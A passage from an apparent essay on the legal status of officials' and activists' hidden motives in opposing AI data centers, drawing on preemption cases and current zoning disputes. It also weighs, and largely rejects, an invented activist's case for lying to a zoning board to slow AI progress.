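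The judges found an economic reason for the law in a report by the legislative committee that had proposed it. The report described the waste problem as "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". Plants were producing spent fuel faster than anyone was finding places to store it. If storage ran out, utilities might have to shut reactors that their customers were still paying for.

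The utilities had some reason to be suspicious. The legislature had passed the moratorium as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot initiative that would also have restricted new plants and that openly cited the threat to California's land and people. Voters rejected the initiative. The Court declined to infer the moratorium's purpose from Proposition 15. It said that legislators vote for the same law for different reasons, and that looking for the true motive would be pointless because California could have stopped new plants one at a time on economic grounds. The justices accepted the state's "avowed economic purpose" and upheld the law.

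Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, thought a state could refuse nuclear power because it was dangerous. In his view, Congress had reserved decisions about how to build and run a reactor safely, but had not forced states "to be blind to whatever special dangers are posed by nuclear plants". California's committee would therefore not have needed an economic argument.

### Vermont looks for another word

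Vermont Yankee, a nuclear plant owned by Entergy, had a federal license that ran until March 2012. In 2005 and 2006 Vermont passed two laws, Acts 74 and 160, that required the plant to close after that date unless the legislature voted to keep it open. Previously, a state utility board had made such decisions and Entergy could appeal them to the Vermont Supreme Court, but no court could review the legislature's failure to act. In 2011 federal regulators renewed the license for twenty years. The legislature never gave its approval, and Entergy sued.

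In *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin* (2013), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit began with the text of the Vermont laws, most of which was unobjectionable. Act 160, for example, told legislators to consider the state's need for power, the economics of storing waste and the alternatives to nuclear energy. But the judges also looked beyond the text, because otherwise a state could defeat almost any federal law by publishing a report with an acceptable reason in it.

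The judges next asked whether the laws would bring the additional renewable energy and cheaper power Vermont said it wanted. When California passed its moratorium, customers generally had to pay for whatever their local utility built, but by 2006 the market had changed. Vermont Yankee sold its power wholesale and supplied only about a third of what the state used. Vermont's utilities were free to buy from cheaper or greener producers whether the plant ran or not, so closing it would do little for either goal. The state had even approved a purchase from a nuclear plant in New Hampshire.

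Finally, the judges relied on the trial court's review of the legislative record, which included many hours of audio recordings. When witnesses told a Senate committee that it could not regulate radiation safety, its chair replied, "Okay, let's find another word for safety." Another legislator said, "we carefully don't use that word here". A state official advised a representative to use the term "aesthetic issue" for a question about the value of keeping the plant. When work on Act 74 ended, one representative was pleased that the committee's findings had been "emasculated and sanitized".

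The court concluded that officials had known about the legal problem and "disguised their comments accordingly". It accepted that many legislators probably also had lawful concerns, but found that Act 160's primary purpose was radiation safety and that the same concern had motivated Act 74. It blocked Vermont from using either law to close the plant.

Judge Susan Carney agreed only reluctantly. The two laws mostly changed who would decide the plant's future and, apart from a few waste storage requirements, did not regulate how Entergy ran it. She doubted that Congress had meant to stop a state from declining to host a reactor. She also warned that a rule based on motive gives states an "irresistible incentive" to "mask their concerns about safety". Vermont lost partly because its legislators had talked freely while being recorded, and legislators elsewhere could learn from the case to speak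 more carefully.

Carney's warning is convincing, but concealment alone might not have saved Vermont's laws, because the court had already found that the official reasons did not fit what the laws did. A state that wants to hide a safety motive still needs a real economic problem that its law would help to solve, as California had. If it has one and its legislators keep quiet about safety, it will probably win, while a franker legislature with an equally good economic case might lose.

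Two weeks after the ruling Entergy announced that it would close Vermont Yankee anyway, because the plant could not compete with cheap natural gas.

### Virginia's uranium

The largest known uranium deposit in the United States, about 119 million pounds, lies under Coles Hill, Virginia. State law bans uranium mining. States control mining on private land, but federal regulators control milling the ore to extract the uranium and storing the radioactive waste. A company that wanted to mine the deposit said Virginia had banned mining to prevent milling and waste storage, which the state was not allowed to regulate.

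Virginia won 6–3 in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), but no majority agreed on how courts should treat motive. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for himself and two others, thought courts should generally look at what a state did, not why. According to SCOTUSblog's *Virginia’s moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted*, he reasoned that investigating motive encourages legislators to "resort to secrecy and subterfuge" instead of debating openly. He also reasoned that it could let one state's ban survive while another's identical ban fails, and that it assumes a body with many members has a single purpose.

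Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and two colleagues thought Gorsuch had gone too far. They reasoned that Virginia's motive for banning mining on private land made no difference because the federal government doesn't regulate it. Chief Justice John Roberts and the other two dissenters would have examined the motive. Roberts objected that Virginia, unlike California, had not offered a reason unrelated to radiation. Six justices therefore refused to look for a hidden motive in this case, but Ginsburg's group and the dissenters, also six in total, thought motive could matter in some other case. Ginsburg and one of the dissenters, Stephen Breyer, have since left the Court.

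Ginsburg's opinion draws a distinction that could help towns. She wrote that a state may regulate an "upstream activity" within its authority even if only the federal government may regulate a "downstream activity." Building a data center is upstream of training an AI model in it. If Congress ever gave a federal agency sole authority over AI safety, a town could compare its ban on data centers to Virginia's ban on mines. The developer would compare the data center to a nuclear plant, whose construction federal regulators control because of what will happen inside.

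### When officials must give a genuine reason

Ten days after the uranium decision, in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court did reject an official's stated reason. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had added a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Records showed that Ross had wanted the question well before the Justice Department asked for it, and that his staff had looked for an agency to make the request. Five justices called the explanation contrived and sent the decision back to him.

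The Court said that judges may not reject an agency's stated reason merely because the agency also had unstated ones. It rejected Ross's explanation because that explanation seemed to have had almost nothing to do with his decision. The Court treated him differently from the Virginia legislature largely because federal agencies must explain their decisions so that courts can review them, and legislatures usually don't have to.

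A zoning board ruling on a special permit is in a position more like Ross's. State law governs the board, and judges normally read only the official record unless someone produces strong evidence of bad faith. A board member who fears AI has a good defense if they also believe the noise findings, but not if they wrote to a friend that the noise was just something to put in the findings.

### Cell towers

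A 1996 federal statute, 47 U.S.C. 332(c)(7), lets local governments keep their zoning power over cell towers but bars them from refusing one "on the basis of the environmental effects of radio frequency emissions" if its emissions meet federal limits. Courts have read "environmental effects" to include effects on health. A refusal must also be in writing and supported by substantial evidence.

Many people oppose cell towers because they fear radiation. Lawyers and campaigners commonly advise them to talk to the board about views, property values and whether the phone company needs the site. This sometimes works, since courts have upheld refusals based on specific evidence that a tower would spoil a view. Judges are less receptive when a permitted reason depends on fear of radiation, which is not a permitted ground for refusal. In *AT&T Wireless Services v. City of Carlsbad* (2003), a federal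 judge in California held that an expected fall in property values does not count if it comes from fear of radio emissions.

A board can also lose in court by being open about its reasons. In *T-Mobile Northeast v. Loudoun County* (2014), a Virginia county refused to allow a cell tower and listed radio emissions as one of several reasons. A federal appeals court ruled against the county because of that reason, even though the others were of a kind the law allows.

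The statute restricts governments, so a resident may still tell the board that radiation frightens her. But her honesty might hurt her side, because the phone company can cite a hearing full of such testimony as evidence of the board's real reason. An activist who keeps quiet about radiation therefore protects the board's decision as well as her own credibility. Opponents of data centers can't yet fully rely on that excuse, because Congress has not passed a similar rule about AI risk.

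### The challenger's motive seldom matters

Courts look much less closely at why people sue. In December 2023, after a 29-hour hearing, the supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia, rezoned about 1,790 acres for the Prince William Digital Gateway, a 23-million-square-foot complex of data centers near Manassas National Battlefield Park. Twelve residents challenged the decision. Andrews (2026) reports in *Virginia Appeals Court upholds block on Prince William Digital Gateway project* that the county had planned to advertise the hearing in a newspaper on November 28 and December 5, but failed to confirm the first advertisement, which never ran. It published notices on December 2, 5 and 9 instead. The public could not see the rezoning documents until December 7, five days before the hearing.

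A county judge declared the rezonings void in August 2025 because a missing advertisement meant that the notices had not met the legal requirements, and the Virginia Court of Appeals agreed on March 31, 2026. The judges did not need to consider whether the residents cared about the battlefield, the noise or AI, because the notices were defective either way. The same opponents had lost another lawsuit a few weeks before the August ruling, when the appeals court held that the supervisors had no statutory duty to consider public input, so the 29 hours of testimony helped the opponents less than the notice error did.

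Courts have let people sue on grounds they plainly didn't care about. When Manhattan Beach, California, banned plastic shopping bags, a coalition of companies that made and sold them demanded an environmental study, arguing that shoppers would switch to paper bags and that these were worse for the environment. In *Save the Plastic Bag Coalition v. City of Manhattan Beach* (2011), the state's Supreme Court allowed the suit despite the companies' obvious commercial interest, but ruled that the city didn't need to do the study.

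An older case is closer to the invented residents' group Fox Hollow Neighbors. In the 1950s, railroads hired a public-relations firm to turn Pennsylvania's voters and officials against long-distance trucking, and the firm disguised its material as the work of independent groups. The truckers sued under antitrust law. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the US Supreme Court disapproved of the deception but ruled for the railroads, holding that antitrust law did not punish people for trying to influence government, whatever their motive. The ruling shows how much insincerity the law tolerates in petitioners, but it is not an argument for the tactic.

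There are good reasons to treat officials and challengers differently. An official uses public power over somebody else's property, while a challenger can only ask a judge to enforce a rule. A challenger's hidden motive doesn't change whether the county broke that rule. Investigating challengers' motives would also let wealthy developers intimidate residents by demanding their emails.

But challengers face some limits. Lawyers in federal court must certify that a filing has no improper purpose, such as harassment or unnecessary delay. This rule could cause problems for an AI-risk group that wants delay for its own sake, though judges seldom punish anyone for a legally sound claim. Federal plaintiffs must also show that they face a concrete and fairly immediate injury. A general fear of AI catastrophe probably wouldn't qualify, but living across the road from a data center's cooling fans would.

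An AI-risk group that wants to sue may therefore need a neighbor like Joan as the plaintiff. The group can pay her lawyer, but the American Bar Association's model rules require her consent, bar the group from interfering with the lawyer's judgment, and leave the decision to settle to her.

### Monroe Township

In March 2025, Monroe Township in southern New Jersey changed its plan for a property owned by the developer Hexa Builders so that the plan allowed data centers. *New Jersey Data Center Bans Draw a Second Developer Lawsuit* (McKillop, 2026) describes what happened next. In January 2026, the planning board approved two warehouses on the site. The council then had the board draft standards for data centers, including limits on noise, emissions, water and lighting. The council scheduled the standards for introduction on March 11 but took them off the agenda.

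After that night's meeting, the mayor and council members met with Food & Water Watch and other environmental groups, according to Follow South Jersey's *Data Center in Monroe Twp. Shuttered Before Development Starts* (2026). On April 22, two weeks after Hexa applied to turn one warehouse into a data center, the council removed data centers from Hexa's plan and banned them throughout Monroe Township. The planning board declared Hexa's application incomplete on May 12, the day before the ban took effect. Hexa sued for more than $300 million on June 5.

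One of Hexa's claims is that the township violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by treating data centers worse than warehouses and other large users of water. Under the lenient test for ordinary economic rules, Hexa has to show that the difference has no rational basis, and the township says Hexa's own complaint contains several possible ones. Hexa's lawyer, Jim Maley, thinks the township is just following a trend. "Nobody is giving any testimonial, any scientific reasons for the good of the community," he said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A South Jersey town banned data centers* (2026).

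His best precedent is probably *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985). The US Supreme Court struck down a Texas city's demand that a home for people with intellectual disabilities get a special permit, because neighbors' dislike and unfounded fears did not justify it. But the justices were worried about prejudice against vulnerable people. A court is unlikely to extend the same protection to servers, particularly when draft standards on noise and water show that the township had considered ordinary nuisances.

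Hexa also argues that the ban violates freedom of speech, because data centers carry social media and AI and are therefore "a medium of expression". This argument has some support, since in 1983 the US Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, so a government can violate the First Amendment by burdening the tools of speech. Monroe replies that its ordinance regulates construction and has nothing to do with any speaker or message. On the facts so far, Monroe has the better argument, because Hexa can lease servers or build elsewhere and nobody in Monroe has lost internet access.

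Hexa's more routine claims may be more dangerous to the township. Hexa says Monroe gave inadequate notice and acted arbitrarily under state zoning law. The ordinance even makes it a violation to apply for approval of a data center, which goes well beyond regulating where buildings go. McKillop advises towns to leave a record that shows "planning rationale rather than reaction", and Monroe's sudden move from draft standards to a total ban makes it look reactive. The township also has a procedural defense. The site is in the Pinelands, a protected region, and Hexa did not get a new certificate that the township says the application needed.

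The township moved the case to federal court, and in July it asked for permission to seek dismissal. Maley wanted a state court to decide the zoning claims first. The federal judge had not responded to either side when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on the dispute on August 5. Residents raised objections about water, pollution and noise, and nobody seems to have accused Monroe's officials of hiding a fear of AI catastrophe.

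In July another developer sued Andover Township, in northern New Jersey, over a similar ban. InsiderNJ's *A Rocky Date with Data in Andover* reports that, according to letters in the case, the property's owner plans to build a warehouse, not a data center. If so, the developer may struggle to show that the ban has harmed it, and the outcome may depend on that.

### A "manufactured emergency" in Imperial County

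Imperial County, a farming area in the California desert, approved a data center of nearly a million square feet that would be the state's largest. Its supervisors then reversed the approval and froze new data centers, at first for 45 days and later until June 2027. The developer sued. Trellis' *California Judge Skeptical of County's Data Center Freeze* describes an argument about pretext at a July 2026 hearing. Sebastian Rucci, who is both the developer and its lawyer, said the county had yielded to public pressure and used a "manufactured emergency" to justify itself.

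Judge Jeffrey Jones asked the county's lawyer where the serious risk to residents was. The county had said only that it wanted to study data centers and knew people were concerned. California law lets a county adopt this kind of urgent freeze only if it finds a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare, and wanting to study data centers doesn't obviously show that such a threat exists. Jones didn't rule at the hearing.

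Citing AI risk would not have helped the county much, because the county could hardly have shown that the threat was immediate. Evidence that the data center would strain a particular canal or substation would have helped much more.

### Right-to-compute laws and federal preemption

Some legislatures have tried to protect computing from local hostility. Montana passed the first "right to compute" law in April 2025. It requires government restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This test is close to the strictest in constitutional law and far harder to meet than the ordinary test for zoning. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has promoted a version for other states.

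Montana's law lists some interests that count as compelling, including preventing or stopping common-law nuisances caused by the physical infrastructure of data centers, and making sure that operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI have a plan for managing the risks. The list doesn't mention the danger of training a powerful model. A Montana town that opposed a data center would have a strong legal reason to cite noise, whatever its officials feared. A court would first have to decide whether refusing a building permit restricts the use of computers at all, and the town would argue that a zoning rule about buildings does not.

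Federal preemption of state AI rules has been a separate fight. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed White House advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt many of those laws, but not state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from general permitting reforms. The order itself does not preempt any state law, because preemption requires a valid federal statute or regulation.

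A federal law like that would make motive more important. A town could still refuse a data center because of its noise, but if it refused because of the danger of AI models, a developer could argue that the refusal was really a state AI rule and therefore invalid. Towns would then be in much the same position as Vermont. They aren't now, because no federal agency has exclusive authority over AI safety as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does over nuclear safety.

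### Whether it helps a town to say that it fears AI

Under current law, a town that openly cites AI risk will usually hurt its case or gain nothing. The harm is clearest when a board rules on a single permit, because AI risk is probably not a permissible ground for refusal. A board that cites AI risk alone will very likely lose. If it also makes well-supported findings about noise, a court may uphold the refusal on those findings, but citing AI risk will have given the developer an extra argument.

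A council that passes a general ordinance faces less legal risk under the federal constitution, because courts applying the lenient test don't ask whether a rational purpose for the law was the council's real one. State law may still be an obstacle.

Openly citing AI risk could also strengthen a free-speech claim against a town. In *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), the US Supreme Court upheld limits on where adult cinemas could open because the city was mainly concerned with their effects on the neighborhood, not the films. The justices refused to strike the rule down just because some officials might also have disliked the films. A town that is mainly worried about noise but also mentions AI would fit that decision well. A town that bans data centers because of what AI models might tell people would have a harder time, though it could reply that it fears what the systems might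 do, such as help someone build a weapon, and not the ideas they express.

Openness has one legal advantage, since nobody can expose a motive the town has already disclosed. Developers can often get officials' emails through public-records requests or in a lawsuit, and a message about finding "another word" for AI would cast doubt even on honest findings. But an official who never writes such a message loses nothing by keeping quiet, so a town's lawyer will usually advise her to talk about the noise. She can do so honestly if she would vote the same way on an equally loud warehouse.

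## Whether the stakes could justify a misleading argument

Neil, the invented activist who gives a county board a false figure for a data center's water use, could admit that he is lying and still think he is right to do it. He would say that AI might kill everyone, and that the harm of one false number at a county hearing is small compared with the benefit of reducing that danger. This consequentialist argument, which judges an act only by its results, has four premises.

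1. Slower growth in computing power lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe.
2. Refusing permits for data centers slows that growth.
3. Honest arguments would not get the permits refused.
4. Misleading people does less harm than the refusals do good.

Neil needs all four. If any one is false, he has no reason to lie even by his own standard.

### Does a delay make AI safer?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has argued that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes that claim but leaves open whether a year or two would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, says it would not be enough and that making the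 risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

Both concern a delay that developers or governments choose and then use for safety work. A shortage of data centers is a cruder kind of delay. A company short of chips may cut safety experiments before it cuts its next model. Its researchers also keep finding more efficient methods during the shortage, so capabilities could jump when the chips arrive. The first premise is plausible for a long, planned slowdown but much less certain for a brief shortage.

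### Where refused data centers go

When a town refuses a data center, the developer may build it nearby. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes developers responding to local opposition by targeting adjacent districts with weaker protections, and gives the example of a project that met resistance in Memphis, Tennessee, and moved across the state line. *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums — and Slower Growth*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, likewise calls a single state's control over data centers "largely an illusion". The claim is convenient for both, since the first uses it to argue for a national moratorium and the second to argue against state ones. Nobody seems to have published how many refused projects developers later built elsewhere.

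Masley has the impression that the big AI companies mostly don't fight local opposition and spend little of their revenue on countering it. He takes this as a sign that it doesn't worry them much. Land is not scarce either. By his figures, all the data center buildings in 2028 will together cover about as much ground as Disney World.

The idea of using local opposition against AI is older than the present backlash. Someone once asked on an internet forum whether NIMBYism (from "not in my back yard", the habit of opposing construction near one's home) could help govern AI by restricting the number of data centers. One of the two replies called the idea rather silly, because demand for data centers is so high that AI companies would just pay more. Housing restrictions push out the poorest tenants first, the critic wrote, so using zoning against AI companies would be like using it to make Elon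 Musk homeless. The critic added that almost any large building can hold a data center, and that companies could always go elsewhere. The other reply was friendlier and suggested learning from how NIMBY groups organize, for instance by recruiting powerful older people as advocates.

The critic was right about demand but underestimated the obstacles. If a town bans a project, the company can't get a permit by offering more money. An ordinary warehouse also can't supply several hundred megawatts. Electricity is the strongest reason to doubt that relocation is always quick, because a developer that loses a site with a good grid connection may wait years for another. Masley agrees that power is the main bottleneck, but says that other counties are usually competing for the projects that one county rejects.

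### How much time a refusal buys

According to Masley, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates that a state that banned data centers for a year would probably delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Even that estimate assumes that nobody builds the blocked data centers elsewhere.

Masley repeats the estimate without the calculation behind it, but a formula from another debate gives a rough check. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

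(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

In this model, a developer that loses 1% of its research computing power makes software progress about 0.45% more slowly, a delay of about 39 hours over a year. A ban would therefore have to remove between 0.13% and 0.25% of the computing power to cause a delay of 5 to 10 hours. That share is plausible for New York, which Izaguirre (2026), in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*, identifies as the first state to ban data center construction. It is probably too low for a state such as Virginia or Texas. If a state would have supplied 5% of the computing power, the same formula gives a delay of about eight days, again assuming none of that computing power moves elsewhere. The formula leaves out the benefit of training larger models, so these figures are rough.

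For comparison, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, this six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although the project thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

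Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier AI system to help develop the next one. This does more, because it slows the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Gould and Bostock used the same model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would arrive.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
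| One state bans data centers for a year | AI progress in general | 5 to 10 hours |
| One leading developer starts pretraining six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days |

Every row except the first comes from the same model, which has wide uncertainty, so those rows are not independent evidence for each other. Refusing to approve a building also differs from delaying a training run because it removes computing power for years. But that loss begins only when the building would have opened, often a year or more after the hearing. If dangerous capabilities arrive before then, the refusal will not have delayed them.

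### Algorithms and computing power

Better algorithms let a developer do more with the chips it already has. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

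That is a small amount of computing compared with the capacity of the data centers that towns are fighting over. Suppose a recent AI chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second and draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. Then 13,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about three months, drawing about 26 megawatts. The 1.1-gigawatt campus that Monroe County, Georgia, refused could have hosted about forty such training runs at once. A developer that lost that campus could still train a model of that size in many other places.

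But developers also use computing power for the many experiments that come before a finished training run, and Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli makes a similar point about Anthropic's recent acceleration, 80% of which the evaluation group METR had attributed to AI doing some of the research. He argues that AI's share falls below half after accounting for the extra computing power Anthropic would have bought to keep that AI busy. He concludes that the evidence favors limits on the computing power companies use for research.

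So the second premise is true in principle, because a big enough cut in computing power would slow AI. But a town can't make that cut by refusing a building permit, because it doesn't control how a company divides its remaining chips between research and customers. A company short of chips can raise prices or slow its chatbot down instead of cutting research. Masley expects this and thinks it would be bad for safety, because the models would keep improving while the public had less experience of what they can do.

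### Many refusals together

Neil's best reply is that he wants more than one county to refuse. Suppose a developer applies to one county at a time and loses six months with every refusal. If half of all counties refuse, it will meet one refusal on average before it succeeds. If nine in ten refuse, it will average nine refusals and lose four and a half years. Many refusals could therefore cause a long delay even if one alone would achieve nothing. Developers can shorten that delay, though, by applying in several places at once.

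Some large states have begun to hesitate about approving data centers. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) reports that in August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told regulators to stop approving grid connections for data centers while the state carries out an audit. The freeze closes off one of the most obvious places to move a project refused elsewhere. But the article also reports that Pennsylvania's governor is offering faster permits and tax incentives to developers who meet the state's standards, although 74% of voters there oppose an AI data center in their community. As long as a few states make similar offers, developers refused elsewhere will still have places to build.

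A national moratorium like the one in S. 4214 would block new data centers across the whole country. Masley says that this, combined with strict export controls, is the outcome that could prove him wrong. Even then, existing data centers would keep running, and companies could spend the money they saved on better algorithms. Lifland notes that America's lead over China is far shorter than the many years of slowdown the AI Futures Project wants, so the project thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Small training runs would make such an agreement harder to police. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post, backslashN (2026) calls Kaplan's figures bad news for plans that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, since unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough to be dangerous.

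The refusals might also change what politicians are willing to consider. A legislator who sees voters reject data centers in town after town may conclude that restricting AI is popular. But Masley worries, though he says he really doesn't know, that voters may come to regard a moratorium as the toughest position on AI, and that a politician who has supported one may see no need for a separate bill on the models themselves. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that moratoria are no substitute for oversight.

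There is little evidence for either prediction, but the content of the argument surely matters. A legislator who hears two hundred complaints about water will probably write a bill about water, so if Neil wants a law about dangerous models, someone has to tell legislators that models are dangerous.

### Would honest argument fail?

Opponents of data centers won 46 of the 47 local measures that Lundry counted in November 2026, and most opponents have ordinary local reasons. In a typical town, Neil's false figure would only add a risk that a court overturns the refusal.

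Honest arguments about AI risk have a weaker record. No zoning board is known to have refused a data center because of AI catastrophe, and the law gives boards good reason not to. But people now make the case openly at higher levels. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* notes that Senator Bernie Sanders is one of the few politicians to cite AI safety as the basis for a data-center moratorium. In Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Amodei called for a slowdown in a September essay and followed it with a sequel in November, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). None of this has yet produced a federal law that slows AI, but a senator and the head of a leading developer are arguing for roughly the same thing as Neil without disguising it.

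The third premise also leaves out the most obvious alternative, which is to present accurate evidence about the site. Ruth does this when she tells the board that she fears AI and hands it the acoustics study anyway. Neil needs to lie only if the accurate evidence is too weak to justify a refusal. In that case the data center is probably acceptable by the town's own standards, and the town may lose a great deal of tax revenue because of a false claim.

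### The sum

Neil may reply that none of this matters much, because even a tiny chance of preventing extinction is worth an enormous amount. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point. A year has 8,760 hours. If every hour of delay is equally valuable, then a delay of 10 hours cuts the risk by

10 ÷ 8,760 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0000114,

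or about 1 in 88,000. Multiplied by 8 billion people, that comes to some 91,000 expected lives. ("Expected" means the number of lives times the probability of saving them.)

That figure is for a whole state's ban, and Neil is lying at one hearing. Suppose the ban would block 50 projects, and his one false sentence makes the refusal of one of them one percentage point more likely. His lie then accounts for a five-thousandth of the total, or about 18 lives in expectation. If there is also a 95% chance that the developer will build the same thing elsewhere, the lie still saves about 0.9 of a life in expectation.

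Some objections to this arithmetic are weaker than they look. If a year's delay would help, some part of that year must make the difference, and each hour has some chance of being the one that counts. This holds even though nobody could do anything useful with an extra 10 hours, or with the extra seven seconds that are Neil's share before relocation. It is also reasonable to care about small probabilities of very bad outcomes, as people do when they wear seat belts on trips that will almost certainly end safely.

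But the same calculation would justify nearly anything. If 18 lives are at stake, it would also permit Neil to forge the acoustics study, commit perjury or bribe a board member, provided he was unlikely to be caught. Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of it seems worth the money. The small probability in the seat belt case comes from records of millions of crashes, whereas Neil gets his by multiplying an assumed benefit by an estimated delay and a guess about the board.

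Neil's opponents can make the same calculation. A lobbyist for the developer may sincerely believe that a longer American lead over China would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point a year. By Neil's reasoning, the lobbyist should hide the noise measurements to get the permit approved.

### When the effect could go either way

The lobbyist's belief is not absurd, and it exposes the biggest weakness in the calculation, that a refusal could make things worse. The technology-policy think tank ITIF (2026) warned that New York's moratorium would push investment overseas. Its concern is American competitiveness, but an activist might worry that a foreign government would supervise AI less carefully. Scattering chips among smaller sites could also make training harder to monitor.

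If a 10-hour delay is equally likely to save or lose 91,000 expected lives, the expected gain is zero. In general, if the probability that the delay helps is *p*, the expected gain is (2*p* − 1) × 91,000 lives. At 60% that is a gain of about 18,000 lives, and at 45% it is a loss of about 9,000. Neil could correctly say that the expected gain is positive even at 51%, but nobody's judgment about AI policy is precise enough to tell 51% from 49%, and higher stakes increase the loss from a mistake as much as the gain from a success.

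Delay also postpones whatever good AI would do. Amodei entered the field because he came to think AI would be the most effective way to speed up medical research. About 60 million people die each year, or nearly 70,000 every 10 hours. If AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, a 10-hour delay would lead to about 7,000 more deaths. That is fewer than 91,000, but these deaths would outweigh the benefit if a year's delay reduced the risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points.

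The fourth premise has a similar problem, because the harm of misleading people includes harm to the cause. On Neil's assumptions, a year's delay is worth 876 times as much as a 10-hour delay. If a campaign of misleading claims won the state ban but lowered the chance of an honestly argued year-long slowdown by more than about 0.11 percentage points, it would do more harm than good. If the campaign were exposed, people would trust AI-safety groups somewhat less, and a small loss of trust would be enough to lower the chance by that much.

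### Rules and other people's emergencies

Many consequentialists think people shouldn't calculate case by case. Rule consequentialists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks a rule that would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted it. A rule allowing people to mislead public bodies whenever they believe a catastrophe is coming would have terrible results, because so many people believe one is coming. Opponents of vaccines, opponents of nuclear power and the developer's lobbyist could all follow it. Boards would learn to distrust everyone, including people like Joan whose only motive is wanting to sleep.

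Masley illustrates this with someone in the 1930s who learns of the discovery of the neutron and realizes that nuclear weapons are possible. If that person used rhetorical tricks to spread a particular theory of the danger, rivals would have equally good reasons to do the same. The debate would split into hostile camps, and people would be too attached to their own side to adjust when the weapons arrived. He thinks that people with extreme beliefs about the future have to be especially careful to show that they don't use those beliefs to excuse breaking ordinary rules.

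Rule consequentialism does not settle the matter as firmly as this suggests. The philosopher Brad Hooker, one of its leading defenders, includes a rule that people should prevent disasters even if they have to break other rules to do it. Human extinction would be a disaster, but the exception covers only acts that would actually prevent one, and Neil's lie would at best delay AI by seconds. Neil could also appeal to Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, who suggested that it might be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. But a campaign that misled enough boards to matter would involve far too many people to stay secret.

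### The unilateralist's curse

In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse, a problem that arises when any member of a group can act alone and the results affect all of them. Suppose that misleading boards harms AI safety, and that 20 activists each decide separately whether to do it. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help, the chance that at least one will go ahead is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The person who acts will usually be the one who has overestimated the benefits most.

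The three philosophers proposed that people in this position should give weight to what the rest of the group thinks and hold back if most would object. Masley says he knows of no AI-safety group spreading false claims about data centers, which suggests that most of Neil's colleagues would object. Neil should treat their restraint as evidence that he has made a mistake. But because the plan is secret, he can't easily consult the people most likely to talk him out of it.

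Conformity has drawbacks too, since a majority can be wrong. People who worried about AI ten years ago would have kept quiet if they had deferred to everyone else. But they raised the question in public, where others could answer them, while Neil would be hiding it and acting on his own answer.

### Respect for listeners' judgment

None of these replies fully explains why the board members would have a complaint. A different tradition, going back to Kant, holds that deceiving people is wrong because it uses their minds as tools. Neil has decided what the board should do and gives its members whatever belief will produce that result. They can't weigh his real reason because he hides it from them.

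Neil might answer that the board members are among the 8 billion people he is trying to save, and that they would thank him if they understood the danger. Perhaps they would, if they agreed with him about the danger, the delay and the lack of alternatives, but reasonable people disagree on these points. Even Lifland and Amodei, who both take the danger very seriously, disagree about whether AI companies should pause. A board member who heard Neil's whole case might reply that 10 hours isn't worth the town's new school.

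Masley recommends talking to opponents of data centers as if they were intelligent friends who had got one question wrong. His advice is partly strategic, since he wants them to join a serious debate about AI, but it also reasonably describes what Neil fails to do.

### Deception in an emergency

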